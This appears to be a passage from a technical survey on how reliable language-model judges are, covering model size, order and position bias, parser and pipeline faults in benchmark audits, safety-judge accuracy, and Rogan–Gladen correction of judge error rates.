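Discussion between judges didn't help. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3 4B, each at a different temperature, criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. The group scored 87.0 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for a single copy. When the copies disagreed at the start, a copy that had the right verdict changed it in 35 to 40 percent of cases.

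### Readable verdicts level off early

For short verdicts, size stops mattering for readability once a model is moderately large. In *SLMJURY*, every judge with at least 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable quick verdict at least 99.9 percent of the time, and only the 0.6B and 1B models fell below that rate. Jayarao and colleagues found a similar pattern in format errors. With thinking turned off, the share of unreadable outputs was 3 to 7 percent for Qwen3 0.6B, depending on the category, at most 2.1 percent for the 1.7B model and at most 0.7 percent for the 4B. Biskupski and Kleber's format test also agrees, since every model that failed it had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

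The threshold depends on how much the judge has to read and write. When Jayarao and colleagues added a list of grading criteria to the prompt, the 4B model's failure rate on Reasoning items rose from 0.7 to 3.4 percent and the 0.6B model's from 7.5 to 16.4 percent. Much larger models can also fail on long tasks, as Llama-3 70B's missing answers on MATH showed.

Unreadable outputs may also explain why the smallest judge scored below chance. With thinking on, Qwen3 0.6B scored 46.6 percent on Chat Hard and 48.1 percent on Safety, which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. But 7.0 percent of its Chat Hard outputs and 4.3 percent of its Safety outputs had no readable verdict. If these were counted as errors, the model was right on about 50 percent of the readable outputs in both categories, which is chance level.

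With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 0.6B gave a readable verdict every time, but its accuracy on Reasoning items was still only 49.5 percent.

### Accuracy keeps rising when the task is harder

In *SLMJURY*, the quick-verdict accuracy of Qwen3 models rose by about 10.8 points per doubling of size between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, 2.8 points between 1.7 and 4 billion, 1.4 points between 4 and 8 billion, and 0.7 points between 8 and 14 billion. The gains clearly shrink as models grow, though the answer key may exaggerate this among the largest models. Larger models did not always score higher on individual benchmarks. The 4B model did worse than the 1.7B on WinoGrande and better than the 14B on GSM-Plus.

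Small judges look much weaker without a reference answer. Laddha and colleagues also had their judges rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5, and counted ratings of at least 4 as yes and the rest as no. Agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.02 for Qwen3 0.6B, 0.18 for 1.7B, 0.31 for both 4B and 8B, and 0.35 for 14B. For the Llama models it was 0.00 at 1B, 0.03 at 3B and 0.24 at 8B. Qwen3 1.7B was a poor judge of summaries even though it marked answers against a key with 86 percent accuracy.

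Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested a wider range of sizes. They collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers in order to study why judges disagree. For 11,765 of these pairs, they compared the judges' overall choices with existing labels, most of which record the preferences of people or of other models. Unreadable verdicts count as errors. Seven of the judges belong to the Qwen3.5 family:

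| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 47.9% |
| 2 billion | 2 billion | 59.3% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 63.8% |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 66.7% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 70.8% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 69.0% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 69.1% |

Between 4 and 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points with each doubling in size and showed no sign of levelling off, but the 122B and 397B models did worse than the 27B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike dense models, use only part of the network for each token. When the models are ordered by the number of parameters they use per token, accuracy rises at every step. Seven models are too few to show whether this number or the total parameter count is the better guide to accuracy, but size comparisons that include both designs can easily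 mislead.

Even Kimi K3, the largest judge with 2.8 trillion parameters, agreed with the labels only 72.7 percent of the time, though where a label records one person's taste, disagreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake. Training also matters, since Qwen3.5 2B scored about the same as an older 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek. Rankings may not carry over to other tasks. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among the 21 they tested could shift by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

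### Stability follows no clear order

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that repeat agreement and raw agreement between wordings rose with size across three Qwen3 models, but the loss due to rewording did not shrink steadily. Other kinds of stability do not improve steadily with size either.

Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six different personas, such as a strict academic reviewer or a lenient teacher, and measured how much each judge's accuracy varied across them. With ten tokens, the spread was 0.1 points for Qwen3 14B, 1.4 for Qwen3 4B and 10.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. With reasoning, it was 0.5 points for Qwen3 14B and 0.3 for Qwen3 4B, while Phi-4-mini's spread rose from 1.1 to 11.7. Some variation is reasonable, since the lenient persona tells the judge to give partial credit. The measure also misses changes in verdicts that cancel out.

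*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) examined order effects by having models judge each pair of texts in both orders. The models compared school reading texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. The table shows the share of pairs on which each model chose the same text both times, and how well the ranking built from its verdicts correlated with the human ranking. The four models in the table ran with greedy decoding at the same precision, so rerun noise did not affect the results.

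| Judge | Texts: same choice | Texts: correlation | Essays: same choice | Essays: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 0.79 | 83% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 0.68 | 34% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 0.83 | 84% | 0.74 |

Within each family, the larger model was more consistent, but this did not always hold across families. On the reading texts, Ministral 3B was slightly more consistent than Gemma 12B, which is four times its size, but ranked the texts less accurately. Gemma 4B gave contradictory answers on most pairs but still produced a respectable ranking.

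Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and sets the probability that one text beats another at 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in strength. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly |Δ|, so a flip barely affects the ranking when the two texts are nearly equal but distorts it substantially when one is much better than the other. On the reading texts, Gemma 4B made the same choice in both orders on only 9 percent of the closest quarter of pairs, compared with 46 percent of the most distant quarter. Across the six judges and two tasks, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

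Thakur and colleagues made a related argument earlier in *Judging the Judges* (2025). As Brocai and Becker summarise it, judges that agree with people much less often than others do can still rank systems almost as well, because a constant bias shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change the order.

A judge can rank systems correctly and still get every acceptance rate wrong, for example by accepting 10 percentage points too many answers from each system. Mistakes on borderline texts also distort a count of yeses unless they cancel out, because every text counts equally.

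The two smallest Qwen3.5 judges show the most severe order effects. Cao and colleagues asked all their judges to compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, in both orders. The 0.8B and 2B models chose whichever answer came second about 80 percent of the time, and the researchers left both out of their main analyses. A judge that picks the second position in 80 percent of its choices can name the same winner in both orders on at most 40 percent of pairs, because doing so requires picking each position once. The 0.8B model gave a definite and matching answer in both orders on 16.5 percent of comparisons. The 2B model did so on 10.6 percent, although its overall verdicts were 11 points more accurate.

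### How a small judge can be stable and wrong

Repeat agreement depends on how far the margin between the two labels is from zero, while accuracy depends on whether the margin has the right sign. A small judge can therefore have higher repeat agreement than a large one but much lower accuracy.

Suppose half the statements are true, and both judges answer in one token at temperature 1. The small judge is strongly biased towards yes, with a margin of 3.5 on true statements and 2.5 on false ones. The large judge is unbiased, with a margin of +1.5 on true statements and −1.5 on false ones.

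| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on true statements | 97% | 82% |
| Yes on false statements | 92% | 18% |
| Repeat agreement | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 82% |

The small judge gives the same answer on repeated runs more often than the large one because its bias toward yes keeps nearly every margin far from zero. The large judge responds three times as strongly to whether a statement is true, and its acceptance gap is 0.64, compared with 0.05 for the small judge. With greedy decoding, both judges would give the same answer every time, and the small judge would accept every statement.

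It is less certain why real judges behave this way. One hypothesis is that small models fall back on a favourite label or position when they can't tell which answer is right. This fits the Qwen3.5 models' preference for the second answer, and Qwen 3 8B's strong position bias alongside near-perfect repeatability. But a model's favourite can change with the task. When the Ministral judges changed their choice after the texts were swapped, they mostly favoured the first text on the reading task and almost always the second on the essays.

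Small judges may rely on surface features such as length. A text's length is the same in every run, so a judge that goes by length will be very consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse answers, Qwen3 4B kept its verdict 74 percent of the time without thinking and 83 percent with it. They ran this test only on the 4B model, so it doesn't show whether smaller models are more easily swayed.

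A small judge might also apply a consistent standard that differs from the one in the labels. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge's overall choices gave to the 87 qualities. The weights were about equally reproducible between halves of the data for Qwen3.5 4B (reliability 0.93) and the 27B model (0.94). When the researchers kept the 4B model's judgments of the individual qualities but learned new weights from labelled pairs, its accuracy rose from 63.8 to 69.5 percent, close to the 27B model's original 70.8 percent. But the same method raised the 27B model's accuracy to 74.3 percent, so differences in weighting explain only part of the gap between the models.

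Finally, some of the difference may come from reasoning mode. If the larger judge reasons at length and the small one answers in a single word, the small judge may be more repeatable only because it reasons less.

These explanations could all be true, and none of the experiments above separates them. A better test would run one series of models of increasing size several times in a single reasoning mode, on labelled texts of varied length, and record the margin between yes and no for every verdict. A model that defaults to one label would have a large average margin toward that label, and a model that relies on length would have margins that correlate with word count.

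## Audits of benchmarks and evaluation pipelines

An audit inspects the prompt, parser, judge and scoring program behind a benchmark or pipeline that people already use, to check whether its scores hold up, whereas most of the experiments so far set out to test a judge. Audits can catch faults that nobody would think to build into an experiment, such as a token limit so low that the provider rejects every request. They can also test a judge in the software that normally runs it, which matters because Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same judge become noisier inside an agent harness. But each audit covers only a few systems, often chosen because the auditors suspect trouble, so audits are better evidence of how badly a score can go wrong than of how often it does.

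### Faults between the model and the score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and changed individual parts of the scoring process. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but the same faults can affect judges. Some of the changes had enormous effects:

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
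|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Raise the output limit from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Let the output continue past its first line break | 0% | 85.9% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | Accept answers that begin correctly, not just exact matches | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Count unreadable outputs as errors instead of dropping them | 100% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4's score of 0.3 percent came entirely from error messages. Its provider refused requests for fewer than 16 tokens, and the parser found a few matching letters in the resulting errors. Gemma 4's score of 100 percent was based on the two readable outputs out of 1,000, both of which were correct. With a standardised prompt and parser, Gemma 4 scored 70.9 percent on the same task. The table's figures for these two models therefore don't measure their ability.

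The choice of parsing rule affected eight models, with a median change of 1.3 percentage points and a maximum of 79.7. Dropping unreadable answers had a broader effect. One benchmark dropped them in a task on rating the severity of software flaws, which inflated the scores of nine of the 10 models by a median of 55.9 points.

Some evaluation choices have no right answer, such as whether to read a model's answer from its text or from its token probabilities. On one benchmark, switching from text to token probabilities raised Gemma 4's score from 45.7 to 86.6 percent and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9 to 59.2 percent, which reversed the order of the two models.

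When Berriche and colleagues applied one standardised pipeline to all eight benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Those moves kept the same direction in at least 97.7 percent of resamples of the questions, so they are not just sampling noise. But the new rankings aren't necessarily correct, because the pipeline relies on a language model to extract and mark the answers.

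The answer keys also had faults. An automated checker examined 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and found the key wrong on 238. The team chose cybersecurity partly because such faults are unusually easy to spot there, since many answers have a fixed form and can be checked against an authoritative source. Other fields may have fewer faults, or faults that are harder to spot.

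*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for multilingual mathematics questions that silently misreads some numbers. It deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so the German "1.000" (one thousand) becomes 1 and "3,5" (three and a half) becomes 35.

### When a second model reads the answers

One remedy for a strict parser is to have a language model find the answer in the text. MedVision, a benchmark on measuring things in medical images, originally accepted an answer only inside a particular pair of tags. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a page of its documentation, this rule rejected 23.0 percent of 43,938 answers about the size of tumours and other lesions. Gemma 4 31B then read every response again:

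| Task | Readable with the strict parser | Readable after the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 93.4% | 98.4% |

For Llama-3.2-11B, the share of readable tumour and lesion answers rose from 14.5 to 97.9 percent. The page calls this share "success", but a readable measurement can still be wrong. The second reading also recovered only a little over half of the rejected tumour and lesion answers. (The paper, *MedVision* (2025), gives a rejection rate of 18.3 percent for this task instead of 23.0.)

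MedVision restricts how Gemma, its reader model, extracts answers from responses. Gemma receives neither the image nor the correct answer, and it must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then checks that the quotation occurs in the response and takes the numbers from it. Gemma can add answers that the strict parser missed but can't change any that the parser found. These rules stop Gemma from inventing a number, though it could still quote an intermediate estimate instead of the final one. Its output varied between runs even with greedy decoding on identical hardware, so the page recommends publishing the saved readings.

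Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether functions in program code contained a security flaw. The prompt required each answer to begin with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". To test how much the choice of reader matters, they had three other models read the answers and report the conclusion of each answer.

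When an answer contained a verdict line, the readers nearly always agreed with it. The median agreement per model was 99.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B and 96.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b. In most of its disagreements, gpt-oss-120b read a "not vulnerable" verdict as vulnerable.

About 5,200 answers, a little over 1 percent, had no verdict line. Each reader labeled between 44 and 57 percent of these vulnerable and failed to choose a label for at most 0.3 percent. One model omitted the line in 19 percent of its answers, and it scored 0.10 with the parser but 0.16 to 0.20 with the readers. In a separate check, Grok 4.3 received 86 empty outputs and labeled every one "not vulnerable". The instruction allowed only true or false, with no option for a missing verdict.

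The readers also disagreed with the parser when an answer contradicted itself, because the parser scored the verdict line and the readers scored the argument after it. A version of gpt-oss-20b modified not to refuse requests labelled nearly every function vulnerable, but the readers agreed with that label only 63 to 66 percent of the time.

Parsing failures made little difference for most models. Replacing the parser with a reader changed the median score by 0.001. Some failures could also be fixed more simply, by adjusting the parser. Ministral 3 8B often put its verdict in bold, and the asterisks made the parser miss the verdict on 14.1 percent of functions. A parser that allowed for asterisks missed only 0.5 percent.

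### High scores from judges that barely discriminate

The models in this audit were themselves yes-or-no judges, and 61 of the 68 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. Each test pair contained a flawed function and the same function after a programmer fixed it. Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score is the share of flawed functions that a model flags as vulnerable minus the share of fixed functions that it flags. This is the acceptance gap with "vulnerable" in place of "yes". The table gives the net score for four models, along with F1, the measure that many published results use. The flag rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

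| Judge | Flawed functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Acceptance gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 56% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 has a clearly higher F1 than Qwen3 8B, but their acceptance gaps are about equal, and GPT-5.2's F1 is barely higher than that of a program that flags every function. The confidence interval for the gap included zero for 37 of the 68 models, so there was no clear evidence that those models could tell flawed code from fixed code.

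Size helped less than one might expect, since the best open model, with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3. Special training for security work didn't help, as seven models tuned for it had gaps between −0.03 and 0.04.

The task is unusually hard because the two functions in a pair may differ by only a line or two, and some flaws can't be recognised without seeing the rest of the program. Nobody measured how well human experts would do. The gaps may be larger on easier questions, but the problem with F1 occurs whenever a judge says yes to almost everything.

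### Altering the judged text

In February 2026 the research organisation RAND released a tool for testing the judge of any benchmark, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool alters the texts that the judge reads. Some changes should reverse the verdict, while others, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase or a longer version with the same content, should not affect it. The tool also sends exact duplicates to measure noise in the judge's verdicts. When the judge assesses an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, the tool edits the record of those steps to add or remove a violation.

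The team tried it with four models as judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety) and HarmBench (harmful content), mainly require yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
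|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 83 | 68 |
| Layout (three kinds) | 73, 83, 80 | 62, 55, 50 |
| Paraphrase | 58 | 72 |
| Longer version | 65 | 77 |
| Meaning reversed | 50 | 63 |

On HarmBench, changes of layout lowered judges' scores more than changes of wording did, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered them far more. Dev and colleagues' general conclusion that layout changes do more harm therefore doesn't hold on FORTRESS. Each test used about ten texts, so a single verdict moves one judge's score by roughly 10 points, and neither result is reliable.

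The scores also don't separate inconsistent verdicts from disagreement with the original labels. A judge that disagreed with the label of the original text would lose points on every altered version, even if it never changed its verdict. The 68 percent score for exact duplicates on HarmBench suggests this happened often. The 50 percent score for reversed meanings on FORTRESS is no better than guessing. However, GPT-4o mini wrote the altered texts, and some may not have reversed the meaning as intended, although a human reviewer accepted them all.

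The third two-class test used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, with 16 records edited to contain a violation and 16 edited to comply. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 29 of the 32 correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged 26 correctly. Opus missed five violations, and Gemini flagged four compliant records as violations. Opus replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

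The graded task gave much lower figures. On Persuade, a collection of school essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the exact score 37 to 53 percent of the time on average. They matched it on only 37.5 percent of exact duplicates and on 60 percent of paraphrases, so altering the essays was not the main cause of the low figures. Requiring an exact match on a six-point scale is also strict. On essays written to represent each level, the judges were off by an average of only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

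Llama 4 Maverick, one of the four judges in the study by Dev and colleagues, has about 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them per token. The paper describes it as a 17-billion-parameter model and suggests that smaller models can match expensive ones. The other three judges are large commercial models of undisclosed size, so the results are only indirect evidence about small judges.

### Rewriting the policy

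In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the judged text fixed and varied the safety policy. Their judges read a record of an agent's actions along with a policy, and returned SAFE or UNSAFE. The study tests three principles. Verdicts should stay the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They should change in the right direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. Any instability should fall mainly on ambiguous cases, meaning those that human labellers had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards.

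A language model produced the rewrites of the policy. Three kinds of rewrite were meant to keep its meaning: rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the verdict to give when in doubt.

Weng and colleagues corrected for noise much as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. They subtracted the disagreement rate between reruns of the original prompt (three runs at temperature 0) from the share of verdicts that changed under a rewrite. The last column shows how many verdicts changed between a strict and a lenient policy, without this correction.

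| Judge | Reruns disagree | Extra changes when meaning is kept | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4 mini would have looked about as sensitive to rewriting as Gemini, when most of its changes were noise.

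The paper's figures contradict its conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Moving from a strict to a lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewriting did, and all but one of those 516 changes went from UNSAFE to SAFE. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the meaning. One example replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", but an employer can authorise access to an employee's data without the employee's consent.

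The paper also reports that, depending on the judge, 18 to 43 percent of changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that the case was clear and the rewrite preserved the meaning. These shares include ordinary noise. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31 percent, even though rewriting changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning did.

Weng and colleagues reran only the original policy, and an audit of another judge shows how much that choice of baseline can matter. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) audited GPT-4.1 as the judge for Arena-Hard and reran both the default prompt and a version that asked for the label alone. Rerunning the default prompt moved the overall score by about one point but changed the result on 21.2 percent of questions. Rerunning the label-only prompt changed 5.6 percent. Between the two prompts, 41.6 percent of results differed. The share beyond noise is about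 20 points if one subtracts the default prompt's rate, 36 if one subtracts the label-only rate, and 28 if one subtracts their average. Most of the difference between the prompts came from extra ties, which a yes-or-no judge can't return.

Gemini 3 Flash often returned broken JSON, which was another problem for Weng and colleagues. They started with 300 records and dropped 55 whose reruns were unreadable. The other 245 had three rewrites each, giving 735 pairs of verdicts to compare. In 153 of those pairs, the verdict under the rewritten policy was unreadable. Excluding these pairs gives the 7.6 percent rate of changed verdicts in the table, while counting them all as changed gives 26.6 percent. The paper reports both figures, like the bounds described earlier for unreadable outputs.

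Even this range is too narrow. The rate would be about 6 percent if none of the 153 verdicts would have changed, and about 40 percent if every comparison for the 55 dropped records also counted as a change. Requesting JSON through the provider's own setting would not have solved the problem, because Gemini accepted the setting but still returned ordinary prose.

When Weng and colleagues repeated the test later, Gemini's range was 3.2 to 17.7 percent. They suggest that providers may have updated their models in the meantime. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller commercial judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second.

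### Replacing the judge

Safety studies often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, as determined by a judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4 percent of the harmful responses, and 83.5 percent of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were correct in 81 to 94 percent of their flags but found only 6 to 65 percent of the harmful responses.

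The reported rate of harmful responses equals the true rate times the share of harmful responses the judge finds, divided by the share of its flags that are correct. If 40 percent of a set of responses were harmful, the classifier would report a rate of about 47 percent for that set, the least sensitive chat model about 3 percent, and the most sensitive about 30 percent.

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. *MUSE* (2026) checked its own GPT-based judge against WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. The two agreed on 98.3 percent of single requests, with a kappa of 0.65, but on only 62.1 percent of conversations with several turns, with a kappa of 0.28. Part of the gap comes from different standards, because WildGuard counts partial compliance as harmful. In many of the disputed conversations, the request was disguised as fiction or role-play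 and the model had only partly complied.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a response could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges often did little better than chance on responses to unfamiliar attacks.

Safety classifiers rarely produce unreadable outputs. In *SafeStart* (2026), only one of 213,816 outputs from Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, was unreadable. The missing data came from the model under test. In the most heavily reduced version of gpt-oss, 162 of 1,416 responses contained no final answer, so the classifier had to judge whatever text there was.

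In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as general judges on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust improvement. They also had judges debate one another, which changed many decisions, but they warn that these changes can't be credited to the debate unless the evaluator has logged parser failures and the default verdicts that replaced them.

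### Valid output with nothing in it

Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, tested eight judges on code comments that other models had written in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Each judge had to read five comments at once, list their errors using 26 categories, and call each comment correct, partially correct or incorrect. The team translated the whole prompt, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments.

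Most judges rarely failed to return readable JSON, but gpt-oss-20b, the smallest, failed on more than 20 percent of prompts. LongCat Flash failed more often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL 235B almost always returned readable JSON in most settings, but often failed in Greek with the step-by-step prompt.

With the same prompt, Qwen3-VL 235B returned valid JSON with empty fields in more than 60 percent of Polish cases and more than 80 percent of Dutch ones. A parser that checks only whether the JSON is valid would accept these outputs, and a program that counts the listed errors would record the comments as error-free. Translating the field names may have contributed to some of these failures, but the study didn't test an untranslated version.

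Among readable verdicts, the best judges reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 with human experts in some languages, but none reached 0.3 in Chinese. The experts usually agreed when a judge called a comment correct, especially in English, but they often considered a comment at least partly acceptable when the judge called it incorrect. If the three labels (correct, partially correct and incorrect) were reduced to pass or fail, with partially correct comments passing, the judges would therefore reject too many comments.

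### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check 320 generated texts, such as performance reviews, against lists of yes-or-no rules. Each judge checked every text 90 times at temperature 0. Average agreement between runs was above 99 percent. For the only small judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, agreement was usually above 98 percent but fell to 88.6 percent on a rule that combined two requirements for the opening sentence.

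The reasons were much less stable than the verdicts. When the rule was a limit of 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only 19 percent of runs on average. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and return yes both times since both are under the limit. If the text had 205 words, the verdict would be stable but wrong. The study had no answer key, so it can't show how often stable verdicts were wrong.

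A judge can give different reasons in different runs and be right each time. If a rule asks for an action-oriented text, for example, the judge may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. But two different word counts for the same text can't both be right, and a short program can count the words exactly. Shergadwala recommends using code to check every rule it can, and a language model only for the rest.

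## Estimating a true rate from an unreliable judge

Many rules cannot be checked by a short program, so the count for those rules has to come from the judge. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can correct that count.

Let t be the share of texts that deserve a yes and y the share that get one. Some yeses go to texts that deserve them and some to texts that don't:

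y = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in t gives y = (1 − specificity) + t × J, where J is the acceptance gap, sensitivity + specificity − 1. The observed rate equals the judge's false acceptance rate when no text deserves a yes, and rises to its sensitivity when every text does. Solving for t gives

t = (y + specificity − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave this correction for medical tests, because the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of the share of people who have the disease. The imaginary factuality judge described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.76, and it said yes to 140 of 250 statements, or 56 percent. The correction gives (0.56 + 0.76 − 1)/(0.88 + 0.76 − 1) = 0.32/0.64, or 50 percent, which is the true share.

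A raw count can also be right by luck if the two kinds of error cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. That judge's count is right when 75 percent of the texts deserve a yes, too high when fewer do, and too low when more do. The judge answers yes to 90 percent of the texts that deserve a yes and 30 percent of those that don't. Because that gap is 0.6, a true difference of 10 points between two systems shows up as 6.

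### What a small gap does to the count

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, October 2025, since revised) measured these error rates for seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. At least two people had already labelled each answer. The sample had 150 answers from the VerifyBench benchmark, of which 49.3 percent were correct, and 100 from its harder version, of which 24 percent were correct.

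Each judge judged every answer ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts, producing 52,500 verdicts. One prompt was the benchmark's own, one also asked for a difficulty rating, and one left out the reference answer. The table covers VerifyBench with the benchmark's own prompt. The total error rate is the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate.

| Judge | Total error rate | Acceptance gap |
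|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.439 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.177 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.109 | 0.891 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.110 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.094 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.132 | 0.868 |

With only about 75 right and 75 wrong answers, the differences among the five larger judges could be due to chance, but the two smallest are clearly worse.

Gemma 3 1B accepted 78.6 percent of the wrong answers and about 87.8 percent of the right ones. If 24 percent of a set of answers are right, it should accept 80.8 percent of the set (0.786 + 0.24 × 0.092). If 50 percent are right, it should accept 83.2 percent. The share accepted therefore rises by 2.4 points for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 22.6 points for Qwen3 32B.

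The correction divides by the gap, so it also magnifies sampling error. If Gemma 3 1B says yes to 83.2 percent of 1,000 texts, that rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Dividing by the model's gap of 0.092 raises the standard error to 13 points, and a 95 percent interval for the true rate would extend 25 points either way. With Qwen3 32B, the standard error after correction would be about 1.8 points. Gemma 3 1B would have to judge about 50,000 texts to match that.

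The correction assumes that the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. If the measured false acceptance rate were 80 percent instead of 78.6, the corrected estimate would fall from 50 to 41 percent in one case and from 24 to 10 percent in the other.

Gemma 3 1B also gave no readable verdict in 23 percent of its outputs, compared with an average of about 3 percent for the other six models. It did much worse when asked for a difficulty rating, giving at least three readable verdicts out of ten on only 79 of the 150 VerifyBench answers.

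Zhang and Martinez dropped the unreadable outputs. Counting them all as yes or all as no would have changed a judge's total error rate by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven judges. If a judge's outputs are unreadable equally often for right and wrong answers, counting them as yes raises both sensitivity and the false acceptance rate, so the gap between the two hardly changes. The yes rate does change, but the correction works under either rule as long as the evaluator used the same rule when measuring the error rates.

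### Why ten votes can be worth fewer than two

Majority voting over reruns assumes that each vote brings new information. Let r be the correlation between two votes on the same text, measured among texts with the same true label. Then N votes carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten votes at r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8. The formula can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand votes would be worth less than 2.

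On VerifyBench, Zhang and Martinez found correlations between votes of 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of judge and prompt, so ten votes provide only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent votes. Someone who treated the ten votes as independent would typically report a standard error 2.7 times too small. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

It is high because a judge accepts some wrong answers nearly every time and others almost never. The judges' difficulty ratings explained little of this variation, partly because the judges rated almost everything easy.

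Repeated runs also agree more often when the correlation r is high. If a judge accepts a fraction a of the texts in one class, two runs disagree on a fraction 2a(1 − a)(1 − r) of them. By this formula, two runs of Gemma 3 1B would disagree on only about 3 percent of the VerifyBench answers, and so would two runs of Qwen3 32B, even though the two models have very different gaps.

### Estimating the error rates without labels

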